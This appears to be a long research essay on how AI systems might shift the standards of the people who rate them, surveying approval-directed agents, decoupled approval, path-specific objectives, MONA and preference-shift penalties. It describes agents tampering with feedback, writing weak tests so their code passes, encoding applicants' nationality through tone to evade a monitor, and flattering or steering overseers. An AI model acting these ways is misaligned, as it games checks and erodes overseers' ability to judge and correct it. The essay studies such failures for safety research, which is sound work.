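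Most of the gap between the two groups comes from people who came to prefer human company after trying it, rather than from a shift towards AI. Based on the published group sizes, about 68% of the people assigned to the AI had already preferred one, and that share barely changed. Among those assigned to a person, the share preferring AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Some participants who had first asked for a human did come to prefer the AI after talking to it, and talking to it also raised people's opinion of how supportive an AI can be. These changes may be a fair response to new information.

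Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily. Participants' preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), an updated report on the trial's other outcomes found no significant effects of the assigned conversation type or mode of interaction. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because people who were already struggling used it more.

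Personalising an assistant may change how people use it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek advice from a language model daily for five days. Some of the models drew on earlier conversations or on a survey about the user, and people who used these sought advice and shared information differently from the rest. This difference doesn't establish that personalisation changed what people would accept from an assistant.

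None of these trials trained a chatbot on its participants' approval. The researchers chose how the chatbot would behave and measured the effects. This may reflect who leads such research. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on lasting interactions between people and AI, reports that psychologists, behavioural scientists and human–computer interaction researchers have led this work, rather than specialists in language models. The trials can show that flattery affects people over time, but not that training would lead a chatbot to discover and exploit those effects.

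### Influence on the people who grade the work

Developers now test some models for their ability to manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative methods and how much it changed people's beliefs and decisions. The work extends tests that Google reported in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro, a document describing the model and its safety checks. The participants were not the model's own overseers, so the tests can show a model's ability to influence people, but not whether it would use this ability on those who grade it.

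Evidence about graders is more indirect. Williams and colleagues trained an assistant on feedback from users, but the users were simulated. Wen and colleagues used real evaluators, but the evaluators' verdicts did not train the model. Feedback from real users helped train the withdrawn GPT-4o update, but OpenAI's account includes no measurement of whether those users' standards changed.

For a direct test, researchers would have to train an assistant for weeks or months on ratings from the same people. Before and after, these people would grade the same set of answers, none written by the assistant, with all the relevant facts in front of them. If they came to accept unsourced answers they had once rejected, while a group whose assistant did not learn from their ratings showed no such change, that would be good evidence of a shifted standard. To show that the assistant was exploiting the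 shift, the researchers would also need to train a copy whose later ratings came from new people, and check whether it influenced its users less.

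## Agents that judge plans by present approval

An agent can be guided by its overseer's approval without trying to maximize the approval it receives. It can choose an action based on what she would think of it now, ignoring how she will feel about it afterwards. Paul Christiano proposed such an agent in *Approval directed agents*. It estimates the rating its overseer would give each available action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

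Suppose the assistant could either look up figures for the heat pump or begin a long campaign to make its user care less about figures. An agent that maximises her ratings over the next year might choose the campaign. An approval-directed agent considers how she would rate the campaign if she heard about it today, and she would rate it badly.

### What the overseer contributes

The overseer's judgments in this rule are mostly hypothetical. She doesn't have to rate every action, so one person can oversee many agents. The agent can estimate what she would say after hours of thought, or with help from computers and assistants, even if it has to decide within a second. Christiano hopes to strengthen overseers as agents improve, partly by having one agent advise on how to oversee its successor.

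The overseer's judgment limits the agent's decisions, because the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. In chess, it would pass over a brilliant move that she wouldn't recognise as good even after studying the board. But Christiano expects mistakes to do less harm than they would in an agent that pursues a goal. An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from people who would correct it. If an apathetic overseer rates an approval-directed agent's actions superficially, the agent works half-heartedly, and she will soon notice unless she has approved of hiding the problem.

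The overseer's ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If she gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. If she instead gives 0.995 to an unnecessary detour, the agent takes the detour. Similarly, if an overseer treats a lasting change in her own judgment as a minor harm, the agent will risk causing one.

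Christiano later used the term *act-based* for approval-directed agents and others that follow a person's short-term preferences about what to do next. For example, an act-based agent might do whatever its user would do in its place. He admitted that it wasn't entirely clear how these agents differ from ordinary goal-directed ones. Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects doubts on this point. One is that an approval-directed agent still maximises something, namely approval, so it might try to trick its overseer into approving.

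### Who scores the plan

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) explains why it might not. It starts with an agent that gains by altering whatever produces its reward. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, because current-reward-function optimisation solves it. The current utility function generally gives a low score to a plan to edit it.

The hard problem arises when the utility function depends on how much a person likes something. Protecting the function doesn't help, because the agent can still manipulate the person. Demski suggests that approval-directed agents avoid this problem in a similar way, by using the person to evaluate individual actions.

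Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, sets the two solutions side by side:

| What the agent would otherwise maximise | How it could cheat | What scores its plans instead |
|---|---|---|
| The output of its utility function | Edit the function | The function as it is now |
| The output of a person's evaluation | "Brainwash the human" | The person as she is now |

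A person generally gives a low score now to a plan to brainwash her, even though she would give it a high score after the brainwashing. Her objections lower a plan's score, so the agent doesn't need a list of forbidden kinds of manipulation.

### Approval before or after the action

Whether this works depends on what counts as present approval. In one version of Christiano's proposal, the overseer rates some actions and the agent learns to predict her ratings. A reader objected that she may enter a rating after the agent has changed her. If some argument would convert her to alien values and make her give the agent the highest rating, the reader expected the agent to show it to her.

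Christiano replied that four ratings matter, since she could rate either action and could do so with or without having seen the argument. We can fill these in with invented numbers:

| | Her rating if she hasn't seen the argument | Her rating if she has |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving her alone | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Showing her the argument | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An agent that maximises the rating it will actually receive compares 0.8 with 1.0 and shows her the argument. Christiano's agent compares both actions as rated by the same overseer, but it doesn't know which version of her will be doing the rating, because that depends on what it does. If it thinks there is a probability p that it will show her the argument, the expected ratings are

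leaving her alone: 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p

showing her the argument: 0.1(1 − p) + 1.0p.

Leaving her alone is better if p is below about 0.47. The agent will therefore either leave her alone or show her the argument, depending on which it expects to do. Christiano accepted that such a belief could be self-fulfilling and that it was hard to know what would happen.

He put more weight on two other protections. The designer can define approval as the rating the overseer would give if the agent did not take the action, so that only the first column counts. The designer can also make each action too small to contain a whole plan for taking control of the overseer's ratings.

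The first protection removes the effect of the action under consideration but not the effects of earlier actions, which have already helped shape the overseer.

### The superintelligent messiah

*Corrigible but misaligned: a superintelligent messiah* (2018), a thought experiment on the forum LessWrong, compares a corrigible AI to a charismatic leader who sincerely tries to help his followers. They would consider him corrigible because he is open about his intentions and listens to their criticisms. But he might also decide that they should all drink cyanide, and they might happily agree.

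In the story, researchers build an AI that tries to act only in ways its operators would approve of. It prevents a global catastrophe, cures diseases and lets people upload their minds into a virtual world. At their request, it makes that world more and more wonderful, until everyone there has chosen to spend eternity in blissful meditation.

The last moral philosopher on Earth then asks the AI to help suffering wild animals. The AI replies that this would take computing power from the uploaded people, who would strongly disapprove of any disturbance. It agrees that they would have wanted to help the animals if they had thought about it before entering their bliss, but they never did. They had approved of each step, and the AI had not known far in advance where the steps would lead.

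*Reframing misaligned AGI's* describes a similar danger. It compares an AI that learns from approval to a friend who is drastically more powerful than you and who misunderstands and dismisses your concerns.

The messiah story originally claimed that such an AI would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men. Christiano replied that this confused two objectives. The agent chooses actions that would receive high approval when shown to a person, rather than actions that will bring it high approval in future once carried out. Turning people into yes-men helps only with the second objective.

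The author retracted the claim about yes-men but still expected the AI to push people's behaviour in some undesirable direction. The author argued that approval of the next action leaves too much undecided. For example, someone told only to keep an infant alive in the wilderness will inevitably affect the child in many other ways that the instruction doesn't specify. Christiano replied that choosing the action with the highest expected score leaves nothing undecided.

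Christiano was right that the rule selects an action, except when two actions tie. But the overseer may rate an action without considering its effects on her or being able to foresee them. The agent's choice can then affect her in ways that neither of them chose. This supports the retraction, since the agent has no general reason to make her easier to please. It also leaves the story's ending possible.

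### Steps that are each endorsed

The author's remaining objection was that a person could follow a series of suggestions, enthusiastically endorsing each one, and end up almost anywhere, and that most of those places would be bad.

Suppose the user's concern for sources is 90 on a 100-point scale. Some of the assistant's replies lower it by two points each, a change too small for her to mind. After 30 such replies, it has fallen to 30. She would have rejected a plan to lower it that far, had anyone proposed one.

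If each reply were equally likely to raise her concern by two points or lower it by two, the typical net change after 30 replies would be about 11 points. A 60-point change would require the replies to keep pushing in the same direction. An influence incentive could cause this, but so could a habit left over from training or the user's own short-term wishes. In the messiah story, the push comes from people who keep asking for a more enjoyable world.

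Rice records one defence of Christiano's proposal, which is that the agent considers actions one at a time and so can reach a bad outcome only through a chain of actions that the overseer would approve of individually. Rice adds that the strength of this defence seems to depend on what counts as a single action. Very small actions make it harder for the agent to seize control in one move, but easier for the overseer to miss where the chain is going.

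An overseer could ask the agent what it is trying to achieve. In the comments on *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018), Christiano considers an AI that talks to him in order to change his values without his knowledge. He would disapprove of this however pleasant the conversation was. If he asked about its aim and it answered truthfully, he would tell it to stop. To continue, it would have to lie or ignore him, and he hopes that further questions would expose the lie.

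Armstrong replied that true answers can also mislead. In one of his examples, a valet helping an ageing billionaire write his will can influence it by choosing which family photographs to put on top of the pile. If the billionaire asked a manipulative AI in the valet's position what it was trying to achieve, it could truthfully say that it was helping him write the will as well as he could.

Wei Dai gave a harder case, in which the AI hides nothing. It tells its user that she should probably care about something she doesn't, and offers to lay out the best arguments on both sides. But its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, and when it makes the arguments easy to follow, it also makes them very convincing. Although it answers all her questions honestly, she ends up with the wrong view.

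Christiano accepted that this could happen. He wanted an AI that helps people the way they want to be helped, not one that rules out moral error, and he pointed out that people make moral mistakes without AI too. Dai answered that small errors about how a user wants her values to change could build up. She may also have only a vague idea of what she wants, and then the AI's own tendencies will largely determine the outcome. Christiano agreed that these were open problems, but gave them a lower priority than making AI corrigible. He later said it was plausible that changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the last few centuries had altered people's values, in ways they wouldn't endorse, more than AI will.

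Dai's objection still holds after Christiano's reply about yes-men. Judging plans by present approval removes a reason for the agent to steer its overseer, but it doesn't correct her judgments if they drift. The historical comparison offers some reassurance about the size of the problem, but it is Christiano's guess, and an assistant that people consult every day about everything may influence them faster than schools or churches did.

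The line between helping and manipulating is also unclear. In the discussion of the messiah story, one reader imagines asking an AI to help him survive. It converts him to a religion, partly because a church would give him a support group. The AI's overseer regards this as religious education and approves. The AI was trying to help, but an overseer with a different idea of manipulation might have stopped it.

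### A stand-in for the overseer

Even if the overseer's standards stayed the same, she couldn't rate all of an agent's plans. Byrnes points out that a person going about their day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. He estimates that useful AI systems would need billions or trillions of evaluations, and their plans might be in a form no person could read. In practice, the agent would need a *stand-in*, a learned model that predicts the overseer's ratings.

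Demski had already asked how we could trust such a model. It may sometimes disagree with the real overseer, and an agent looking for the highest rating could find those cases. Suppose the model wrongly gives top marks to one bad plan in a million. Someone who checks ten plans will almost certainly miss the error. An agent that considers a million plans has about a 63% chance of finding at least one such plan, and it may then choose it over every good one.

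Adding more examples won't necessarily correct the stand-in. Demski describes a system that learns from labelled examples what counts as building a bridge. It might instead learn the concept "whatever the people in charge of training labelled as a bridge". That concept fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, so more labels of the same kind can't rule it out. He suggests asking people about made-up cases, including imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything. For an overseer's stand-in, this might mean asking her to rate plans that would change her own ratings. But she can only answer properly if the agent can describe those plans in terms she understands.

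Christiano proposes to address errors in the ratings by making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed as well. The overseer wouldn't approve of searching for actions that she overrates, so the agent wouldn't search for them. This helps only if the stand-in recognises such a search. An ordinary search for good plans can also find overrated actions by accident.

The second problem Demski and Byrnes raise is competence. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. The present overseer doesn't know what the phrase means, so neither she nor an accurate copy of her can judge the plan. If the agent takes only actions she understands, a rival system without that limit may be far more useful.

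One reader suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the stand-in can follow. The reader's reasoning was that either the new idea is nonsense and the stand-in should reject the plan, or the AI built it from simpler ideas that it can explain. Christiano would give the overseer more time and better assistants, but he warned that very long reflection could change her priorities, so he preferred to ask what she would say after a few hours at her desk under normal conditions.

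Both remedies give AI systems more chances to influence her. An assistant that explains a difficult plan chooses what to emphasise and which comparisons to draw, and the less she knows about the subject, the more her judgment depends on those choices. The agent could also submit its explanation for her present approval, but she would judge it with the same limited knowledge.

### Pride in one's honesty

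Byrnes doubts that Christiano's proposed training methods would solve these problems, but thinks the idea of judging plans by present approval may be worth keeping. As evidence that a mind can work this way, he describes Alex, who takes pride in being honest and greatly admires Hugh, an honest man.

Alex wants Hugh's approval. He could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest, and Hugh would be impressed if the trick worked. But when Alex considers the plan, he imagines what Hugh would think of it now, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. The plan therefore feels bad before Alex acts on it. The imagined Hugh serves as the stand-in, scoring plans inside Alex's thinking. Byrnes attributes the pleasant feeling of pride to a hypothetical innate drive he calls "Approval Reward".

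Byrnes disputes the cynical view that Alex is only afraid of getting caught. He argues that people sometimes act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for acting that way. He also accepts that other motives can outweigh pride, so Alex may trick Hugh anyway.

The analogy makes it plausible that imagined approval can keep people from manipulating someone whose approval they want. It is weaker evidence that this restraint would hold in an AI under heavy pressure to find the best plan. Pride in honesty also doesn't protect Hugh from sincere influence, since Alex could talk him into lower standards over many years without lying.

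A reader also objected that nothing corrects imagined approval if it diverges from what is actually good. Alex may be wrong about what Hugh thinks, and Byrnes acknowledges that only Alex's beliefs about Hugh matter to the mechanism. The admired figure might even be a cartoon character, who can't correct Alex.

Byrnes said that his essay contained no plan for making AI safe, and that he studies such cases to learn how motivation works. If even a few people sometimes act this way, brains can do it, and engineers may learn something from how they do it. In a comment on an earlier essay, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he wrote that he had strong concerns that Approval Reward wouldn't work in a highly capable AI, but no proof that it couldn't. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a longer follow-up, he wrote that his new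 ideas still need a great deal of scrutiny.

### Retraining on a changed overseer

One way to supply the missing feedback is to ask the real overseer for new ratings from time to time and retrain the stand-in on them. This corrects the stand-in's errors about her, but if the agent's earlier actions have changed her, the retrained stand-in also learns that change.

Suppose the user always rates an answer with sources 0.75 (the numbers here are invented). At first, she rates a quick answer without sources 0.8 if the question is trivial, 0.7 if it is moderately important and 0.6 if it is as important as the one about the heat pump. The assistant gives whichever kind of answer its stand-in rates higher. Between one version of the stand-in and the next, she gets used to the quick answers she sees, and her rating of a quick answer rises by 0.1 for every question.

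| Version of the stand-in | Quick answer, trivial question | Quick answer, moderate question | Quick answer, heat pump | Where the assistant gives quick answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Trivial questions |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Trivial and moderate questions |
| Third | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | All questions |

Each version of the stand-in predicts her present ratings perfectly, so checking its accuracy would reveal no problem. The assistant also never chooses an answer in order to change her. Yet by the third version, the assistant has stopped giving sources for the heat pump, a choice the first version would have rated 0.15 lower than the alternative.

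Christiano wrote that an approval-directed agent's overseer can become wiser and better informed, but that her values are stable. If so, retraining will teach the stand-in what she has learned without changing what she cares about. In the example, her standard changes too, and new ratings alone don't show whether she has learned that quick answers are usually right or has simply got used to them.

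A developer could avoid copying this change by never retraining the stand-in, but it would then keep its original mistakes and lack information about heat pumps that came on the market later. The developer could also keep the first version alongside the latest one and show the user every case where their judgments differ. She might side with the latest version each time, because her standard has already shifted. But she would at least see how far it had moved in total, which she couldn't see from any single step.

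## Training that gives no credit for later changes in the overseer

Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with later rewards as well as immediate ones, so it can reinforce replies that make the user less demanding. *Myopic training* gives an action no credit for what happens after the current step or episode. This is the one-period case of the break-even example, where trying to shift the overseer is never worthwhile.

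An ordinary agent chooses its action at step t to maximise the expected value of

r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Setting the discount factor γ to 0 leaves only r_t, which also removes credit for useful preparation. An assistant that searches for heat pump figures gets no reward until it uses them, so it might never search. Developers can make up for this by having the overseer judge how useful each step will be. They can instead keep long-term credit and remove or penalise only the part that comes from changing the overseer.

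### Rating an action the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train the agent on the overseer's approval of each action. The overseer considers the action's long-term consequences when rating it, so the algorithm can set the discount factor γ to 0.

Giving no credit for later changes in the overseer doesn't help if an action affects its own rating. Suppose a user would rate a sourced reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, but flattery improves her mood, which adds 0.4 to her next rating (the numbers are invented). The flattering reply then gets 0.9, so training favors it.

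*Decoupled approval* removes this advantage. At each step:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy.
2. It carries out the first.
3. The overseer rates the second.
4. The algorithm adjusts the probability of the second action according to that rating.

If the assistant flatters its user half the time, her good mood now raises the average rating of both kinds of reply by 0.2. The sourced reply averages 0.9 and the flattering one 0.7, so the true gap of 0.2 remains. Uesato and colleagues prove that, on average, the policy-gradient version of the method updates the agent as if nobody had tampered with the ratings. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action.

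The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores feedback to the agent as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
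| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Short-sighted approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from short-sightedness. The short-sighted agent tampered only when it came across a block on its way to the apples. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. In the Q-learning versions, decoupling cut tampering from 26% of episodes to 12%. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

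The approval in this experiment came from a program trained on the true rewards, so there was no person to influence. When a person gives the approval, the assumption behind the proof is likely to fail in exactly the cases that matter for overseer-shaping. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises its own rating in particular. Flattery that improves the user's mood may raise all her ratings, but a reply that belittles sources raises her rating of unsourced replies.

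Suppose such a reply adds 0.4 to her next rating, but only if that rating is for an unsourced reply. If the assistant sends unsourced replies a fraction p of the time, those replies get an average rating of 0.5 + 0.4p under decoupled approval, while sourced replies still get 0.7. Training therefore favours sourced replies when p is below one half and unsourced replies when it is above. This fits Uesato and colleagues' suspicion that some guarantee would still hold if self-aggrandizing actions were rare enough. But the example assumes that each effect wears off after one rating, and lasting effects can add up even when the attempts are rare.

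### Leaving out effects that run through the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to train an agent that can plan ahead but gets no credit for reward it gains by changing *delicate* parts of the world. A part of the world is delicate if its ideal state is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily harm it. The paper's example is a person's political beliefs, and an overseer's standards also fit the definition.

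The agent scores each action by the reward it would expect from taking that action if the delicate part still developed as it would have under some default action. The causal diagram for this objective has no path from the agent's decision to the delicate part, so the agent has no incentive to control it. The designer can estimate how that part would have developed by simulating a trusted policy, assuming a typical rate of change, or holding it at its present value.

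In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent with the path-specific objective scores the short way as if the person were still on the path, so it goes the long way.

If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, including a random move by the agent, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues say this flexibility is often desirable, but it is less so when the change is in an overseer. An assistant that had accidentally lowered its user's standards would have no reason to lower them further, but it would still take advantage of the lower standards.

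Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated news service from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Its users become more interested in whatever topics it shows them, and those who get good recommendations visit more often. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because a service may reasonably earn loyalty by serving its users well. Their objective reduced the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy, and loyalty changed as much as before.

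The main difficulty is working out what would have happened to the person otherwise. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't establish this, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to decide which changes in a person the objective should ignore. Advice about heat pumps, for example, is useful only because it changes what the user believes. An objective that ignored every effect on her mind would give the assistant no credit for good advice, so designers would have to separate her beliefs about heat pumps from her standards for answers.

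### A forecast in place of results

*MONA* stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent chooses the action that maximises

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can learn a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

The researchers compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same feedback.

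In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The overseer, another language model, checked whether each test was valid and correct but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Suppose the program must decide whether a triangle has two equal sides. Ten tests that all use such triangles would be correct, and a program that always answered "yes" would pass. The ordinary agent learned to write tests like these, which made the program easy to write. The MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on thorough tests that neither agent had seen. This is the closest of the three to overseer-shaping, because the agent helps set the standard for its own work.

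In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent did not learn to do this, and it scored roughly as well as possible without using nationality.

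The third was a small grid called Camera Dropbox. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera then ends the episode. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and pushed both boxes in for extra reward. The MONA agent pushed in only one.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) quantified this contrast using the original team's released data. The ordinary agent exploited the camera 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. However, this MONA agent had a perfect forecast. When the study replaced that forecast with learned ones in small trials, the best calibrated version still never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The study attributes this drop to insufficient training. If so, a better-trained overseer might reverse much of it, but the trials didn't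 show that.

The forecast must not depend on what happens after the action. In the loan environment, the researchers tried scoring each rewritten application by the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to that signal. The same problem could arise with a human overseer who waits a year before rating the assistant's advice, because the assistant can gain from whatever it did to her standards during that year.

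This creates a dilemma for developers, because later results can also expose deception. *MONA* discusses a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce flattery by showing overseers the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it. *MONA* itself recommends using forecasts and relying on other methods to catch deception within a single step.

### Penalising shifts in preference

The recommender study by Carroll and colleagues used a penalty instead of cutting off credit. The designers first have to predict how a new recommender would change people. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to simulate how those users' preferences would develop under the new recommender. They then train the recommender to maximise

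engagement by current preferences + ν₁ × engagement by original preferences + ν₂ × engagement by "natural" preferences.

The natural preferences are those the user would have developed with random recommendations, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. The recommender scores worse on the added terms if it shifts users to tastes that its items satisfy, when those items would not have satisfied their original or natural tastes. A company would have to use the learned model both to train the recommender and to check the result. To test that check, Carroll and colleagues compared the model's estimates with the true preferences of their simulated users. For recommenders trained inside the learned model, the true total of the three kinds of engagement was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it estimated 7.17 for the unpenalised recommender, more than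 twice the true score. A company could therefore have chosen the better system while underestimating how harmful the other one was.

A penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues accept that their reference points are crude and that the method will penalise some harmless recommenders. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive to change someone's preferences from creating an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because good arguments should be able to change people's minds. If a user learned to ask for better evidence, that would count as a shift, and a penalised assistant might try to prevent it.

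### When selection brings the incentive back

An agent may learn only from immediate reward while its developer selects agents on their results over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this selection can give agents an incentive that their own learning did not.

They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
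|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now, but cooperating earns 1 more on the next move. Cooperating therefore means giving up reward now to improve later conditions, as an agent does when it shapes its overseer. An agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0 should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. None received credit for later reward, but those that happened to cooperate did better over time and were less likely to be replaced.

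This happened even when selection followed every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so it faces better conditions when selection takes place. A similar correlation led to cooperation without any outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent with γ set to 0 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it was mostly comparing the reward of 0 for continued cooperation with the −0.5 for continued defection. Setting γ to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave short-sightedly.

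Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. The agents rotate through separate copies of the environment, so when one agent improves its conditions, the next agent to arrive benefits. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly its original level, except in some small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

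Context swapping did not work when Farquhar and colleagues tried it on the simulated news service. Population-based training had made recommendations more accurate and users' interests drift faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, it also led to more drift at the same level of accuracy. Context swapping slowed the drift at first by slowing learning, but the recommenders eventually became more accurate and caused more drift than before. This happened because users grew more interested in whatever the service showed them, and accurate recommenders kept showing them the same topics.

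### Choosing between versions of an assistant

The company in the earlier example runs the same kind of outer loop when it tests two versions of its assistant for three months and keeps the one with the higher ratings. This holds even if it trains both versions with no credit beyond the current reply. Suppose one version makes its users less demanding and ends with an average rating of 0.8, while the other ends with 0.7. If new users would have rated the first version 0.6 and the second 0.7, the company has selected the worse assistant because of its effect on the people who judged it.

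Shortening the test doesn't fully solve this, because if the current assistant has already taught people to like brief, confident answers, a new version that writes the same way has an advantage from its first day. This resembles the correlation in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent benefits from conditions that its own earlier behaviour created.

The company could use context swapping by having new users make the final comparison, or by moving people between versions during the test. Moving people would let each version benefit from users whom the other had made easier to please, so a version would gain less of an advantage by shaping its users. Neither approach would help much if nearly everyone already used the same assistant. Both would also hide a real benefit if one version had taught its users to ask better questions.

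Krueger and colleagues didn't test releases of real assistants, so the size of this effect is unknown. It could be small compared with ordinary differences in quality. But myopic training may not remove the incentive if developers choose between versions of an assistant by long-term ratings.

### Performance on long tasks

The strongest practical objection to myopic training is that it makes agents worse at long tasks. *MONA* acknowledges that its agents will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinarily trained agents. It gives the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but later turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who scored each move by how promising it looked would not have rewarded that move.

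How much performance the agent loses depends on how well the overseer can forecast. *MONA* proves that with a perfect forecast the agent loses nothing. If the forecast correctly predicts how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Few overseers can forecast that accurately for a task that takes hundreds of steps, and *MONA* notes that developers increasingly train language models on tasks with many steps.

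Developers can compromise by crediting an action for the results of a limited number of later steps. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon made up for a poor forecast but made the agent more likely to exploit the camera. Even with a very noisy forecast, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent did the task well without exploiting the camera. They could do this because they knew what exploitation looked like, so a developer who can't recognise a shifted standard couldn't choose a horizon in the same way.

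In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They thought monitoring would catch most problems, because agents were still weak and did low-stakes work. They made an exception for cases where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitors to find them. There is a good case for including an overseer's standards in this exception, because the overseer is best placed to notice if they fall, but by then may no longer see anything wrong.

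For long tasks, path-specific objectives look more promising in principle. A developer could credit a coding agent for a program that still works a month later, but not for making its reviewer less careful. This would avoid many of the drawbacks of short-sightedness, provided the developer could estimate how the reviewer would have judged the work without the agent's influence.

### Influence within a single step

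An agent that gets no credit for later changes in the overseer still has an incentive to influence her approval of its current action. *MONA* says that its method can't prevent a chatbot from choosing replies that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Much of the behaviour that Williams and colleagues found could still have been rewarded, since encouraging a harmful plan or claiming a false success takes only one reply. Letting the agent explain its action before the overseer rates it would help her judge the action's long-term value, but would also give the agent another chance to persuade her.

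The length of a step therefore matters a great deal. A step might be one sentence or a whole day's work that ends in a report. If a developer treats the day as one step, the agent gets credit for any influence it had on the overseer before she rated the report. *MONA* advises making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and smaller, by a safe margin, than the agent would need to do serious harm. Shorter steps make direct influence easier to spot, but they require more ratings and make the plan depend more on the overseer's foresight.

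### Drift without an incentive

Because side effects remain possible, Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because many sources already influence people. A user who relies on one assistant for most of her advice has less of that protection. On the simulated news service, even random recommendations changed people's interests.

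A myopically trained agent may also influence people for reasons that this training neither creates nor removes. In an example from *MONA*, a developer gives a model a "character", and the model then pursues aims that its reinforcement learning never rewarded.

Preventing drift may even require an agent to look ahead. Without a penalty, the short-sighted recommender in the study by Carroll and colleagues scored higher than the long-term one on the sum of the three kinds of engagement (9.69 to 6.33). With the penalty, the long-term recommender scored higher (16.05 to 12.90). The short-sighted recommender could respond to the penalty only one step at a time, while the long-term one could avoid recommendations that would later lead users away from their original tastes.

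## Does the corrigibility basin argument assume a fixed overseer?

Neither planning by present approval nor myopic training guarantees that an overseer's standards will stay the same. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano argues that a design need not be perfect, because an agent that starts out close enough to corrigible will help people correct its remaining faults. A corrigible agent, in his broad sense of the word, helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. He also includes helping to "clarify my preferences", so he expects the agent to have some effect on what people want.

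### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The agent has a roughly accurate idea of what its overseer prefers.
2. The overseer would prefer this idea to become more accurate.
3. The agent's idea is already good enough to include that fact.
4. The agent acts on the overseer's preferences as it understands them, including when it helps to build its successors.
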